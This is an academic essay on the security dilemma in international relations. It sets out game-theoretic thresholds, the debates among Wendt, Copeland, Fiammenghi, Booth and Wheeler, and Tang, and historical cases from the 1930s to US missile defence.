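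The table still gives realists a good deal of support. Conquest may be the end of a state, so *d* can be very low, and lowering it from 0 to −10 raises the required confidence from 67 to 92 per cent. Few governments are that sure of a rival. But the third row shows that a very low *d* is not enough by itself to keep the threshold high. If mutual arming is likely to end in a war nearly as bad as conquest, the state gains little by arming, and the threshold falls back to 67 per cent. The fourth row shows that a very valuable peace has the same effect, because it justifies more risk.

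Realists can also point out that *p* depends on whether a peaceful neighbour would arm out of fear, as well as on the chance that the neighbour is a predator. A state with the payoffs in the second row might think there is a 5 per cent chance that its neighbour is a predator. If it is certain that a peaceful neighbour would show restraint, *p* is 95 per cent, which is above the 92.3 per cent it needs to show restraint itself. But if it suspects that even a peaceful neighbour has a 3 per cent chance of arming out of fear, *p* falls to 92.2 per cent and it arms. The neighbour's fear then turns out to have been justified. Two states can therefore end up armed against each other even though each believes the other is almost certainly peaceful and neither has assumed the worst.

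The last row, where *b* exceeds *a*, is the prisoner's dilemma, so no level of trust is enough. Wendt's side has the stronger argument here, because the absence of a world government does not determine whether *a* or *b* is larger. A state that covets its neighbour's land will prefer to be armed beside an unarmed neighbour, while a state that wants to be left alone and would rather spend the money on something else will prefer mutual restraint. Mearsheimer would answer that even a state that wants only safety should prefer superiority. But if the rival is showing restraint, superiority is valuable only as insurance against what the rival may do later.

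### One predator among many

Realists also argue that some states become aggressive, whether because of human nature, domestic politics or earlier mistreatment by others, and that the rest must then meet force with force or risk destruction. Wendt himself put it this way: "One predator will best a hundred pacifists because anarchy provides no guarantees." He found the argument compelling because it assumes so little, requiring only one state to seek power rather than all of them.

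The case for assuming the worst is stronger when a state has many neighbours. If it has ten, and each is 95 per cent likely to show restraint whatever the others do, the chance that all ten will is only about 60 per cent. If one armed neighbour is enough to ruin the state, that chance falls short of even the two thirds in the first row of the table.

Wendt answered that predators may be rare, and that a predator's effect depends on when it appears and what made it aggressive.

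When there are only two states and one is a predator, the other must defend itself or suffer the consequences. When there are many, the outcome depends on how the others already relate to one another. If the predator strikes soon after the states first meet, its victims defend themselves separately at first, and together only if they come to see a common threat. If the states already live in a war of all against all, they distrust one another too much to combine easily, and any alliance they do form is likely to break up once the predator has gone. But if they already treat the security of each as the responsibility of all, they will defend any member under attack, even one whose fate does not affect their own safety. The group will defeat a weaker predator, but against a stronger one it is in the same position as the victim in the two-state case.

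Reliable allies raise *d* in the formula. If they turn a loss of −10 into 0, the confidence a state needs falls from 92 to 67 per cent, even though anarchy is unchanged and the rival's intentions are no clearer. This counters the claim that one predator spoils every anarchy. But the group has to be strong enough to defeat a predator, so some of its members must keep forces, which outsiders may find threatening. Friendship can therefore remove fear among the group's members and still leave a security dilemma between them and everyone else.

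The cause of a predator's aggression matters because it affects whether other states can end it. A predator whose aims come entirely from human nature or domestic politics teaches others to respond in kind, and they keep doing so until someone destroys it or it changes from within. One that became aggressive because others victimized it might respond to reassurance, or even to appeasement. Wendt thought it more likely that past treatment by others had played at least some part in making a state predatory, and suggested Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as possible examples.

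Germany is an awkward example. The American realist Dale Copeland (2003), in *A Realist critique of the English School*, recalls that in 1938 Hitler used the principle of national self-determination to justify taking Austria and the Sudetenland. Copeland was criticizing a group of mainly British scholars who hold that states form a society with shared rules, and the case shows an aggressor exploiting such a rule. It also counts against Wendt's hope, because German grievances after 1918 may help to explain Hitler's rise, but meeting some of them did not satisfy him. Ambitions can outlast the grievances that produced them, so a government facing a predator has to guess whether concessions will satisfy it or encourage it.

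Wendt also suggested that older realists needed to assume an inborn lust for power because anarchy with an occasional predator does not justify pessimism as relentless as theirs.

### How peaceful the others would have to be

Fiammenghi thinks Wendt misread Waltz. Wendt held that Waltz had implicitly assumed that all states are selfish and cautious. On Fiammenghi's reading, Waltz allowed for states of every kind, including conquerors and pacifists, and required only that they are not all, or nearly all, permanently peaceful. If that condition is met, other states constrain what each state can do, whatever its character. A state may have to ally with a government it detests to resist a third state, as Britain did with the Soviet Union in 1941. States separated by centuries of cultural change can face the same situation and act in much the same way.

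Fiammenghi then asks what Wendt's slogan, "anarchy is what states make of it", adds. If it means that identities can change and that international politics is a social activity, it is true but trivial, since Waltz knew both things. If it means that all the states in a system share norms that make them warlike or peaceful, Fiammenghi thinks it is wrong. He accuses Wendt of shifting from the trivial meaning to the contentious one. Two enemies may each know that the other is an enemy without sharing a set of values.

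Belgium in May 1940 illustrates the difference. Belgian and German leaders both knew that their countries were enemies. In Wendt's scheme, force made Belgium comply with a Hobbesian culture, whose members threaten one another's life and liberty. But Belgium did not seek to threaten any other state's life or liberty and was reacting to an invasion. Fiammenghi concludes that "Hobbesian culture" here is just a label for what one government wanted.

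Wendt dated the Lockean culture from 1648 and treated Napoleon and Hitler as temporary regressions from it. Fiammenghi points out that the same period included the wars of Louis XIV, the War of the Austrian Succession, the Seven Years War, the partitions of Poland, colonial conquest and the First World War. He also argues that the regressions were temporary only because the aggressors lost. He thinks Hitler would probably have won without American intervention, and that the death rate of European states might then have approached 100 per cent. The low death rate of modern states is therefore weaker evidence of shared restraint, since it may partly reflect who won.

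Fiammenghi also argues that individual states change too quickly to be governed by a slow-moving culture. France helped mediate the Peace of Belgrade in 1739, and soon afterwards joined a war that threatened the existence of Austria, one of the main powers. He finds a final concession in Wendt's later work. In 2003 Wendt argued that a world state is inevitable because any other arrangement remains unstable while a rogue great power can use violence without answering to anyone. Fiammenghi sees this as a return to Waltz's view that anarchy is a problem as long as some states are willing to use force.

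These criticisms seriously weaken the idea that one culture governs a whole system for centuries, but they give less support to premise 4. Waltz's condition, as Fiammenghi states it, is that some states will always be ready to fight. This claim about states is very probably true, but it does not follow from anarchy, and a government cannot use it to judge how much to fear a particular neighbour. Canada can accept that the world contains predators and still leave its border with the United States unfortified. Even in the sense that Fiammenghi calls trivial, the slogan refutes the claim that anarchy logically entails mutual fear.

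### Friends who may change

Copeland argues against Wendt that states may fight even if none of them is a predator. In his 2000 review essay *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, reprinted in Guzzini and Leander's *Constructivism and International Relations* (2005), he was willing to grant that anarchy does not dictate what states want. But he argued that their uncertainty about one another's intentions "can be enough to lead security-seeking states to fight" (quoted in *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, E-International Relations).

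Copeland is most concerned with uncertainty about the future. Two governments may each be fairly sure that the other wants only security today, but he argues that they should still worry because new leadership, a revolution, or an increase in power could change the other's aims. The last is especially hard to rule out. A neighbour's good conduct while it is weak is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong, and the neighbour may not know either. States therefore value power as insurance. A state in decline has the most to fear, because it expects to be less able to defend itself later. Copeland argues that dominant powers have regularly attacked rising ones or adopted hard-line policies against them.

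Wendt's own theory makes this worry harder to dismiss. If states became friends through the way they treated each other, they could in principle become enemies again. Wendt expected cultures of anarchy to slip backwards only rarely, but a cautious government will still want to know how likely that is.

The argument applies more to great powers than to small states. Copeland notes that small states often have great powers to protect them and enforce rules on their behalf, so they can rely on shared norms. Great powers have no such protectors, so Singapore's survival is poor evidence of what China or the United States can risk.

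Copeland's argument also bears on whether *a* exceeds *b*. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4 and superiority over a restrained rival at 3. If superiority also protects it against a rival that may turn hostile in ten years, and it values this protection at 2, then *b* rises to 5 and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The state's preferences change because it has begun to think about the future, not because it has become greedy. This is the best argument that anarchy can turn a security seeker into something like a power seeker. But the value of the protection depends on how likely the rival is to change, how dangerous it would then be, and whether seeking superiority would itself help to turn it hostile.

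Whether a state can show restraint also depends on how quickly it could respond. Suppose a friendly neighbour has a 2 per cent chance of turning hostile in any given year, and that being caught unarmed has a payoff of −10, so that restraint requires 92 per cent confidence. A state that can rearm within a year of the first warning needs to trust its neighbour for only one year at a time, and can be 98 per cent sure of it. A state that needs five years to rearm must trust its neighbour for all five, and the chance that the neighbour stays friendly that long is about 90 per cent. Only the first state can show restraint, although both face the same anarchy and the same doubts about the future. Jervis drew a similar contrast between Britain and Austria.

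Keeley's *To the Pacific?*, a review of Guzzini and Leander's collection, finds a "hidden irony" in Copeland's position. Copeland's argument depends on uncertainty about intentions, which raises the question of how states form them, and here Copeland turns to liberal and constructivist theories of domestic politics. That reopens the gap between anarchy and conflict that Wendt exploited in 1992. Keeley concludes that even if Wendt's account of culture is limited, anarchy "cannot bear the burden realists assign to it".

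This objection is right as far as it goes, but Copeland can accept it. A revolution next door is no less threatening to a government if its causes were domestic. Copeland has to give up the claim that anarchy produces insecurity by itself, but he can keep the more practical claim that, under anarchy, nobody can guarantee a state protection from its neighbour's politics.

### Signals a predator would not send

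States can also try to improve the odds. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when they can succeed, using the idea of a *costly signal*, an action that a state with aggressive aims would lose too much by taking. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A promise of peace is not enough, because a predator can make the same promise without risking anything.

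In the earlier example of the northern and southern neighbours, the north could move its tanks and bridging equipment far from the border. If it wants only safety and has good fortifications, it gives up little that it needs, whereas if it is planning an invasion, it gives up the means to carry one out, at least for a while. The concession has to be large enough to deter a predator from imitating it, but small enough for the north to survive if the south turns out to be hostile. There may be many such concessions where defence is easy, but none where attack is easy, because any withdrawal large enough to be convincing would leave the north open to conquest.

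Suppose the south thinks the north is as likely to be a predator as not, and that eight in ten peaceful states would make such a withdrawal but only one in ten predators would. After seeing the withdrawal, the south should raise its estimate that the north is peaceful from 50 to 89 per cent. If the south expects a peaceful north to show restraint, this estimate is high enough when the threshold is two thirds, but not when it is 92 per cent. A further concession, equally hard to fake and not part of the same deception, would raise the estimate to over 98 per cent. When the stakes are high, reassurance therefore takes longer and requires greater concessions, but it is still possible.

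Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. This is evidence against the claim that people must assume the worst whatever they observe. It is weaker evidence about governments, because laboratory participants do not face the risk of invasion.

Outside the laboratory, other states may misread even an expensive action. Copeland points to humanitarian interventions. Vietnam's overthrow of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979 ended a murderous regime, but it alarmed other states in the region and provoked a punitive attack by China. NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999 deepened Russian and Chinese suspicions. Neither intervention was an attempt to reassure anyone by giving up power, but both show that expense alone does not make an action reassuring. Observers also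 have to believe that a state with aggressive aims would not have done the same thing.

Copeland accepts that costly signals occasionally work and can moderate a security dilemma, but he questions how long their effect lasts. A signal shows what a government wants at the time, but it does not bind the next government, or the same one after its power has grown. Gorbachev's concessions, for instance, could not commit his successors. Mearsheimer and other offensive realists give this doubt more weight than defensive realists do. Because present evidence cannot settle future intentions, offensive realists think a state should take opportunities to gain power even at the expense of a rival that has behaved well.

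Some concessions outlast the government that makes them, because they change what a state can do as well as what others believe about it. If the north melts down its tanks, a later and more aggressive northern government will have to build new ones, and the south will probably notice in time to respond. With enough warning, the south doesn't need to trust that government, and the earlier example suggests how much difference a few years can make.

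A state can reassure others by cutting its arms, but this doesn't work for the sources of long-term power. Copeland wrote in 2003 that many American officials feared China would use its place in world economic institutions to build up its strength relative to the United States. China could have reduced its forces to show that it had no aggressive plans at the time, but it would have had to stop growing to remove the fear of what it might want when it was richer.

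## Booth and Wheeler's dilemmas of interpretation and response

Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler separate the dilemma of interpretation, in which a government must decide what a rival is doing, from the dilemma of response, in which it must then decide whether to reassure that rival. In their view, uncertainty about the rival's intentions does not oblige the government to assume the worst.

### Two decisions

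Booth and Wheeler define the security dilemma as "a two-level strategic predicament in relations between states and other actors". The first level is the *dilemma of interpretation*. When another state makes a military move, a government must decide, without certainty, whether the move is only for self-protection or is meant to change the status quo in that state's favour. The second level is the *dilemma of response*. The government must decide whether to try to reassure the other state or to signal, by words and deeds, that it will answer in kind.

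Either choice can be a serious mistake, depending on what the other state wants:

| | The other state wants only safety | The other state is a predator |
|---|---|---|
| **Reassurance** | Tension may ease. | Misplaced trust. The government risks coercion or attack. |
| **Confrontation** | Misplaced suspicion. Two states that meant no harm become hostile. | The government meets a real threat prepared. |

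Psychologists who study trust between groups have focused on the dangers of misplaced trust. Wheeler (2007), in *Psychology meets International Politics*, objected that this overlooks the dilemma, because refusing to trust can also do great harm.

Interpretation comes before response because deterrence is the better policy towards an aggressor, while reassurance is better towards a frightened neighbour. A government with no idea which it faces has no reason to prefer either policy. But a provisional view is enough, since in the earlier formula the government needs only to estimate that *p*, the chance that the rival will show restraint, is clearly above or below the threshold at which restraint is worthwhile. The rival's next move may change that estimate, so Booth and Wheeler hold that a rational government never stops interpreting. It also cannot wait for certainty, because the rival will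 read inaction as a response. When ministers disagree about how to interpret the rival, the dilemma of response becomes even harder, and many governments end up arming and offering talks at the same time.

### Weapons and minds

Booth and Wheeler trace the uncertainty to two sources. The first is the "ambiguous symbolism" of weapons. A shield looks defensive, but it makes an attacker with a sword more dangerous. Delegates to the World Disarmament Conference in the early 1930s asked what is not a weapon in the wrong hands.

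The other source is that nobody can directly access another person's thoughts, which philosophers call the *problem of other minds*. People misread even those they know best. Governments deal with strangers from other cultures and need to be unusually confident in their reading, because a mistake could end in foreign occupation.

Ambiguous weapons and uncertain intentions do most of their harm in combination. A state would have little need to know its neighbour's intentions if weapons could only protect, and weapons would matter less if intentions were clear. British nuclear warheads do not worry the United States, for example, because it trusts Britain's intentions. Jervis showed that technology and geography sometimes make it easy to tell offensive forces from defensive ones, so the claim that uncertainty is permanent rests mainly on the problem of other minds.

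### Dilemma, paradox and strategic challenge

Booth and Wheeler use "security dilemma" only for the predicament of having to decide, whereas many writers use it for the whole process, including its result. They call it a *security paradox* when actors who seek only their own security provoke more tension and end up with "less security all round". Once a government concludes that another state is a definite threat, they say it faces a *strategic challenge* instead of a security dilemma. The government has already decided what its rival wants and now has to work out how to deter or defeat it.

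A government can face the dilemma without producing the paradox if it correctly judges that its neighbour is frightened and manages to reassure it. The paradox can also arise when nobody feels any dilemma. Dean Acheson, for example, felt none because he thought that only an aggressor could fear NATO. If two peaceful governments each wrongly believe that they face a strategic challenge, they will arm against each other without doubting that they should.

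The paradox is hard to identify while it is happening. To call an arms race an example of it, an observer must know that both sides wanted only safety, which the governments themselves could not know. Butterfield thought historians could reconstruct the motives once the fighting had ended. Booth and Wheeler reply that historians still disagree, despite having far more information and no deadline.

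### Britain and Germany in the 1930s

The Treaty of Versailles had limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbidden Germany an air force. In March 1935 Hitler's government announced that it had an air force and would introduce conscription. Britain then had to interpret the move. Germany would have begun by rearming whether it wanted only equality with its neighbours or planned conquest.

Booth and Wheeler describe a choice in which both responses carried risks. Confronting Germany might provoke a nationalism that the humiliation of Versailles had already stoked, while accepting its new military status might give it a lead in any arms race. Britain did some of each. In June 1935 it signed an agreement allowing Germany a fleet 35 per cent the size of its own, and over the following years it also enlarged its own forces. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, a move Hitler could not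 explain as uniting Germans in one state. Britain guaranteed Poland's independence later that month. By then it had settled the dilemma of interpretation and faced a strategic challenge.

Hitler was a predator throughout, so the rivalry between Britain and Germany was never a security paradox. Yet Britain did face a dilemma in Booth and Wheeler's sense, because in 1935 its leaders did not know his intentions. The standard account and Tang's narrower one both exclude such a case. Booth and Wheeler's definition describes the choice as leaders face it at the time, but it also covers rivalries in which one side is to blame.

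### Missile defence

In the early 2000s, the George W. Bush administration said a missile shield would protect the United States against a few missiles from countries such as Iran and North Korea. Booth and Wheeler report fears in Russia and China that the shield could also support an American first strike.

Some invented numbers show how a small shield could do this. Suppose China has 50 missiles that can reach the United States, and American interceptors can stop five. If China fires first, the shield makes almost no difference. If the United States fires first and destroys 45 of the missiles, the shield can stop the remaining five, and China can no longer carry out the retaliation that was supposed to deter the attack. The same interceptors would also stop five North Korean missiles, as Washington said.

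Chinese planners might believe that the sitting president had no such plan and still wonder about later presidents. If they responded by building more missiles, they would restore their ability to retaliate, but the United States would see a growing arsenal. China's test of an anti-satellite weapon in early 2007 had a similar effect. Beijing could easily justify it as an answer to American plans, but the test did nothing to persuade Washington that China's aims in space were peaceful.

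Booth and Wheeler cite Bruce Blair and Chen Yali's observation that China could do nothing to convince American worst-case analysts that its space technology would never become a threat. This is partly because no evidence can show that a future threat is impossible. Governments have sometimes managed without such proof. From 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002, a treaty kept American and Soviet, later Russian, missile defences too small to block a retaliatory strike, so the two sides did not have to trust each other's intentions.

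Booth and Wheeler see uncertainty as permanent, but not the security paradox. They compare uncertainty to a house with many rooms, some much safer than others.

### Fatalists, mitigators and transcenders

Leaders who are short of time and information fall back on general beliefs about how the world works. Booth and Wheeler classify these beliefs into three logics.

*Fatalist logic* treats security competition as inescapable. On this view, a state should mistrust everyone, take what advantage it prudently can, and cooperate only when doing so serves its immediate interests. Booth and Wheeler complain that Mearsheimer, the leading modern exponent of this logic, abolishes both dilemmas. In a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Can the Security Dilemma Ever be Escaped?*, they write that he replaced the dilemma of interpretation "with a rule of fatalism" and the dilemma of response with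 "a rule of offensive potential". In his theory, states need not ask what a neighbour intends or choose between deterrence and reassurance, because they seek more power in any case.

Mearsheimer could reply that a question with only one safe answer is not a dilemma. The criticism therefore succeeds only if assuming the worst is sometimes a mistake, as it is for a state that has time to respond to a warning. Sebastian Rosato, whose work Baker discusses in *Imagining Empathy* (2017), defends the fatalist rule by arguing that intentions are "inscrutable". He holds that a state's ideology, arms policy and past behaviour are poor evidence of its intentions, since great powers have strong incentives to conceal or misrepresent their aims. But these incentives make the evidence less reliable without making it worthless, particularly where deception would be expensive.

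*Mitigator logic* holds that states can dampen the competition but never end it. One version relies on security regimes, which Jervis defined as principles, rules and norms that allow states to hold back in the belief that others will do the same. Booth and Wheeler expect such regimes to fail if each member cares only about its own security. They have more hope for the English School's society of states and for the 1980s idea of "common security", that rivals should seek security with each other instead of against each other.

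*Transcender logic*, which holds that people could build a radically different system, has supporters ranging from advocates of world government to anarchists who would abolish states. Booth and Wheeler criticize many of them for blaming insecurity on a single cause, such as capitalism, patriarchy or anarchy, while disagreeing about which it is. They favour security communities, groups of states that dependably expect to settle disputes among themselves without war, and see Western Europe as the leading example.

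They place the most promising work on the border between the mitigators and the reform-minded transcenders. Like Wendt, they think that fatalism is self-fulfilling.

### Security dilemma sensibility

Booth and Wheeler most want leaders to have *security dilemma sensibility*, which they define as the intention and capacity to perceive and respond to the possible complexity of others' military intentions. It includes understanding that others may act from fear, and understanding "the role that one's own actions may play in provoking that fear". They credit Mikhail Gorbachev with this sensibility.

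This ability affects how much leaders infer from a rival's arms. Suppose they think a neighbour is as likely to be a predator as to want only safety, and that nine in ten predators would arm. The neighbour then arms. Leaders who are sure that their own country frightens nobody may think that only one in ten peaceful neighbours would arm, and will conclude that this one is 90 per cent likely to be a predator. Leaders who realize that their own recent build-up would alarm almost anyone may put the figure for peaceful neighbours at eight in ten. For them, the same news raises the chance of a predator only from 50 to 53 per cent. They still think the neighbour may be a predator, but they treat its weapons as weak evidence of that.

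Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether leaders can do this. Butterfield described a condition of "Hobbesian fear", in which a person vividly feels his own fear of the other party but cannot enter into "the other man's counter-fear". Each side may even suspect the other of deliberately withholding the guarantees that would make everyone feel safe. Herz's early work was almost as bleak, but by 1959 he thought it was possible to "put oneself into the other fellow's place" and see that a rival's apparent hostility might be a defensive response to one's own conduct. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'*, he considered this understanding critical to easing the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. After the Cold War he grew increasingly doubtful that the United States could act on it.

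Baker, who wrote his doctorate under Wheeler, doubts that Butterfield was as fatalistic as later writers have assumed. Butterfield admired historians who could understand people unlike themselves, and thought that those living through a conflict failed to do so because they were caught up in its passions. He never gave a convincing reason why statesmen could not do what historians could. Butterfield's essay is also evidence that people can understand the predicament in general. It is harder to recognize, during a crisis, that a particular rival is acting from fear.

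Leaders who recognize a security dilemma may still be unable to act on that knowledge. Jervis thought that the first step out of a spiral was for at least one side to realize that both might be caught in a dilemma neither wanted. But he doubted that this would have been enough in 1914, when leaders believed that waiting could mean defeat. He wrote that halting the rush to war would have taken "unusual empathy and statesmanship".

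Baker argues that empathy is also missing from theories of costly signals such as Kydd's. These theories explain how a concession can persuade a rival, but not why a leader who distrusts that rival would risk making one. The leader must first suspect that the rival is afraid, and must also know what the other side will notice. Baker cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that political leaders often overlook costly signals and rely on vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on weapons. Withdrawing tanks might therefore convince a rival's analysts but not its president.

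### What happens when people take a rival's perspective

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They prompted some respondents to consider matters from the other country's perspective and measured the effect on their policy preferences. In both countries they found patterns of thought consistent with the security dilemma, especially among Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed people's policy preferences, but often towards escalation. According to the University of Hong Kong's summary of the study, the exercise can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identities or goals.

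Landau-Wells notes in *Effort versus accuracy* (2024) that the direction of the effect depended on what respondents already believed about the adversary. This makes sense, because people draw on such beliefs when they imagine a rival's point of view. Someone who thinks that China wants to dominate Asia may imagine a Chinese leader planning to do so, and become more alarmed.

Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried other remedies on the two publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about economic ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, or the fact that the security dilemma affects both sides. None easily reduced the sense of threat. The last result is the most troubling for Booth and Wheeler, since that prompt comes close to security dilemma sensibility. A survey prompt is a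 weak test of an ability that leaders might develop over years of negotiation, but the results count against the idea that simply explaining the dilemma will weaken it.

Results are somewhat better when the subject is cooperation. Casler and Groves (2023), in *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, surveyed 6,292 people in three waves and asked some of them to take the perspective of China or India on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation. Support for international cooperation rose modestly, but only among people weakly attached to a political party.

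People can also try to understand another person's fears and fail. Landau-Wells ran an experiment with 839 Americans on climate change and illegal immigration. Half described why one of these issues seemed dangerous to them by rating nine kinds of harm, such as physical injury and financial loss. The other half guessed the ratings of people who were worried about the issue. Those who considered the issue dangerous themselves guessed well. Those who did not were right less often than random answers would have been, although their wrong guesses were closer to the actual ratings than random ones. They seem to have tried, but with a mistaken picture of the people they were imagining. Understanding the other side's fears is especially important in the security dilemma, but also especially hard, because each side typically sees no danger in its own weapons, which are what the other side fears.

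Being generally good at seeing things from another position may not help much either. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a US Army War College study, reviews an experiment in which participants moved objects on a partner's instructions and had to allow for what the partner could not see. Sixty-five per cent of the Americans moved a wrong object or had to ask for clarification, but only one Chinese participant did. A similar experiment in Britain and Taiwan found no such contrast, so the cultural difference is uncertain. If it is real, it did not prevent security dilemma thinking among Chinese respondents in the survey by Kertzer and his co-authors.

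Kertzer gives some reason to doubt that leaders, who make foreign policy, would do better than the public. He analyzed 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two groups.

The evidence from officials is more encouraging, though harder to check because they may overrate their own understanding. Baker (2019), in *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*, interviewed former US officials and concluded that some had developed an empathy that helped to reduce tension with Iran. In his earlier thesis, Baker argued that more empathy would have improved the chances of limited cooperation in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the two countries had a common interest in Afghanistan. But he thought that by May 2003, when Iran proposed a "roadmap"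 to better relations, the Bush administration was too set in its policy for a more empathetic Secretary of State to have made a difference.

### Empathy with a real aggressor

Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, observes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, while an insecure state is a more complicated problem. A government that mistakes a greedy state for an insecure one may make concessions that strengthen it. A greedy state also has a strong incentive to appear insecure. A British minister who tried to see the world as Germany did in 1935 would have found real grievances, shared by millions of Germans, and could easily have concluded that meeting them would satisfy Hitler.

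This is a good objection to relying on sympathy, but a weaker one to security dilemma sensibility, which still allows leaders to recognize an aggressor. The leaders who put the chance that their neighbour is a predator at 53 per cent might then see it occupy a defenceless third country. If six in ten predators would do this but only one in twenty frightened states would, the leaders should raise their estimate to 93 per cent. They would then be about as alarmed as the leaders who jumped to 90 per cent at the first sign of arms, but they would reach that point later, and the delay may be dangerous for a state as exposed as Jervis's Austria.

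Governments can reduce that harm by protecting themselves while they find out more. President Obama did this in the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. In an interview quoted by Baker, he said leaders must occasionally put themselves in an adversary's shoes. He recalled that the United States had helped to overthrow an elected Iranian government and had supported Saddam Hussein, who used chemical weapons against Iran. He added that none of this excused Iran's support for terrorism. He based the agreement on intrusive inspections instead of trust. Inspections protect a government whether its rival is frightened or predatory, although they could not stop Obama's successor from abandoning the deal in 2018. Abbe likewise recommends "perspective seeking", which means collecting information that could disprove one's picture of the rival, because imagination alone tends to confirm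 it.

Booth and Wheeler warned that security dilemma sensibility is "not a panacea", and their choice between reading another state as defensive or offensive can be too simple. Van Jackson, in APLN's *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, doubts that either China or the United States has purely defensive intentions, but he still counts feedback loops between them among the possible immediate causes of war. An ambitious state can also be afraid, and a threat meant to restrain it may instead convince it that it must strike first.

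## Tang's narrower definition of the security dilemma

In *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009), the Chinese political scientist Shiping Tang went back to Butterfield, Herz and Jervis and concluded that later writers had stretched their idea to cover rivalries in which one side really was dangerous. Tang's definition, unlike Booth and Wheeler's, excludes Britain's situation in 1935, because Hitler was a predator whether or not the British cabinet had realized it.

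### What Tang counts as a security dilemma

Tang's definition keeps the core of the standard account, in which two states that mean each other no harm arm out of fear. He broke it down into eight aspects and treated three of them as essential:

1. Anarchy is the ultimate source of the dilemma (essential).
2. States under anarchy cannot be certain of one another's present and future intentions, so they tend to fear one another.
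3. Neither side has malign intentions, so the dilemma arises unintentionally (essential).
4. Uncertainty and fear lead states to accumulate power, which inevitably includes some capacity for attack (essential).
5. The process reinforces itself and often produces a spiral.
6. Some of the measures that states take for their security make them less secure.
7. The result can be tragic, such as a war that the two sides could have avoided.
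8. Material and psychological factors regulate how severe the dilemma is.

Tang leaves uncertainty and fear out of the essentials because he thinks anarchy produces them. Spirals, wasted effort and war are possible results of the dilemma, so two states can be in a mild dilemma for decades without an arms race.

Tang's definition depends on what makes an intention malign, which he explained in a 2010 article with the same main title as Posen's, *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict*. He defines a state's motives as its preferences among goals, and its intentions as its preferences among strategies. All states want power, but only malign ones seek it by deliberately threatening others. If two governments both want a secure water supply, and one builds reservoirs while the other plans to seize a neighbour's river, they have the same motive, but only the second is malign.

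Tang therefore rejects the idea of "defensive" or "security-driven" expansion. He counts a state that conquers its neighbours to feel safe as a predator, however sincere its fear. This is awkward for offensive realism, because Mearsheimer expects great powers to seek safety by threatening others. By Tang's test such powers are predators, and a world made up of them would contain threats but no security dilemmas.

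### From anarchy to war

In Tang's account, anarchy creates uncertainty, uncertainty leads to fear, and fear leads to competition for power. This competition activates a dormant security dilemma, which can then lead to war through a spiral.

The neighbours with ten brigades each illustrate the difference between a dormant and an activated security dilemma. The dilemma is dormant while both are content with the forces they have. Each may sometimes wonder about the other, but neither acts on it. When the north raises two brigades and the south answers with three, they activate the dilemma, even though the anarchy and their intentions have not changed.

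Any link in this chain can fail. Two governments may be uncertain but not very afraid, or afraid but unable to afford more troops. Tang therefore describes anarchy as "a necessary and permissive condition" for the dilemma, not its direct cause. Wendt took a similar position from Waltz's early work, although Tang is much readier than Wendt to treat fear as a normal result of anarchy.

Tang also distinguishes what causes a dilemma from what regulates it. A mountain range between the two neighbours would make their dilemma milder, and memories of an old invasion would make it worse. But mountains cannot make a predatory state peaceful, and bad memories do not create a dilemma between states that have not armed. Stuart Kaufman, who studied the break-up of Yugoslavia, repeatedly wrote that ethnic hostility created security dilemmas. Tang replied that "exacerbate" or "aggravate" would usually have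 been a better verb. He added that Kaufman defined hostility as an active wish to harm the other group, which amounts to malign intent and so rules out a dilemma.

Tang dismisses the balance between attack and defence, one of Jervis's two main variables, as "a theoretical hoax that holds little value". This is hard to reconcile with cases such as 1914, when a belief that attack had the advantage clearly shaped what governments did, even if no one could measure that advantage. But Tang's definition does not depend on this claim, because the balance would only make an existing dilemma milder or more severe.

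### Why a spiral is not proof

An outside observer can count brigades and warships but cannot count intentions. Three quite different relationships can therefore produce the same record of measures and countermeasures:

| The two states | Tang's classification | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is a predator | A security dilemma, if they build up power | Argentina and Brazil, which ran rival nuclear programmes before agreeing to mutual inspections in 1991 |
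| One is a predator | No security dilemma | Germany and Britain in the 1930s |
| Both are predators | Deadlock, and no security dilemma | Germany and the Soviet Union in 1939–41 |

The political scientist Jack Snyder called the middle case an "imperialist's dilemma" and treated it as a kind of security dilemma. Tang thinks Snyder was mistaken, because the peaceful state's fear is justified and the imperialist has created its own problem.

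A disappointing outcome, like an arms race, does not by itself show that a security dilemma exists, because policies to deter a real aggressor can also leave a state less secure. As Tang remarks, Hitler wanted to win the Second World War and lost it, but that does not make the war a tragic misunderstanding. Even in a security dilemma, arming is not always futile, since some self-help measures do make a state safer.

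### Real quarrels and imagined ones

Two states can have a real dispute and still be in a security dilemma. Tang asks whether their conflict of interest is one that they could reconcile, and separately whether they believe that they could. This gives four combinations:

| | Leaders think they can settle it | Leaders think they cannot settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **They could settle it** | Argentina and Chile in 1984, when they signed a treaty over three islands near Cape Horn. A dilemma is possible but likely to be mild. | Britain and France in 1859, when Britain began fortifying its naval bases against an invasion that France was not planning. A dilemma exists. |
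| **They could not settle it** | Britain and Germany at Munich in 1938, as Neville Chamberlain saw it. No dilemma, though one side may think there is. | Poland and Germany in August 1939. No dilemma. |

The British and French case fits what Tang calls "a classic security dilemma", in which neither side has malign intentions but at least one wrongly believes that their security interests are incompatible. Britain signed a major trade treaty with France within a year of starting the forts.

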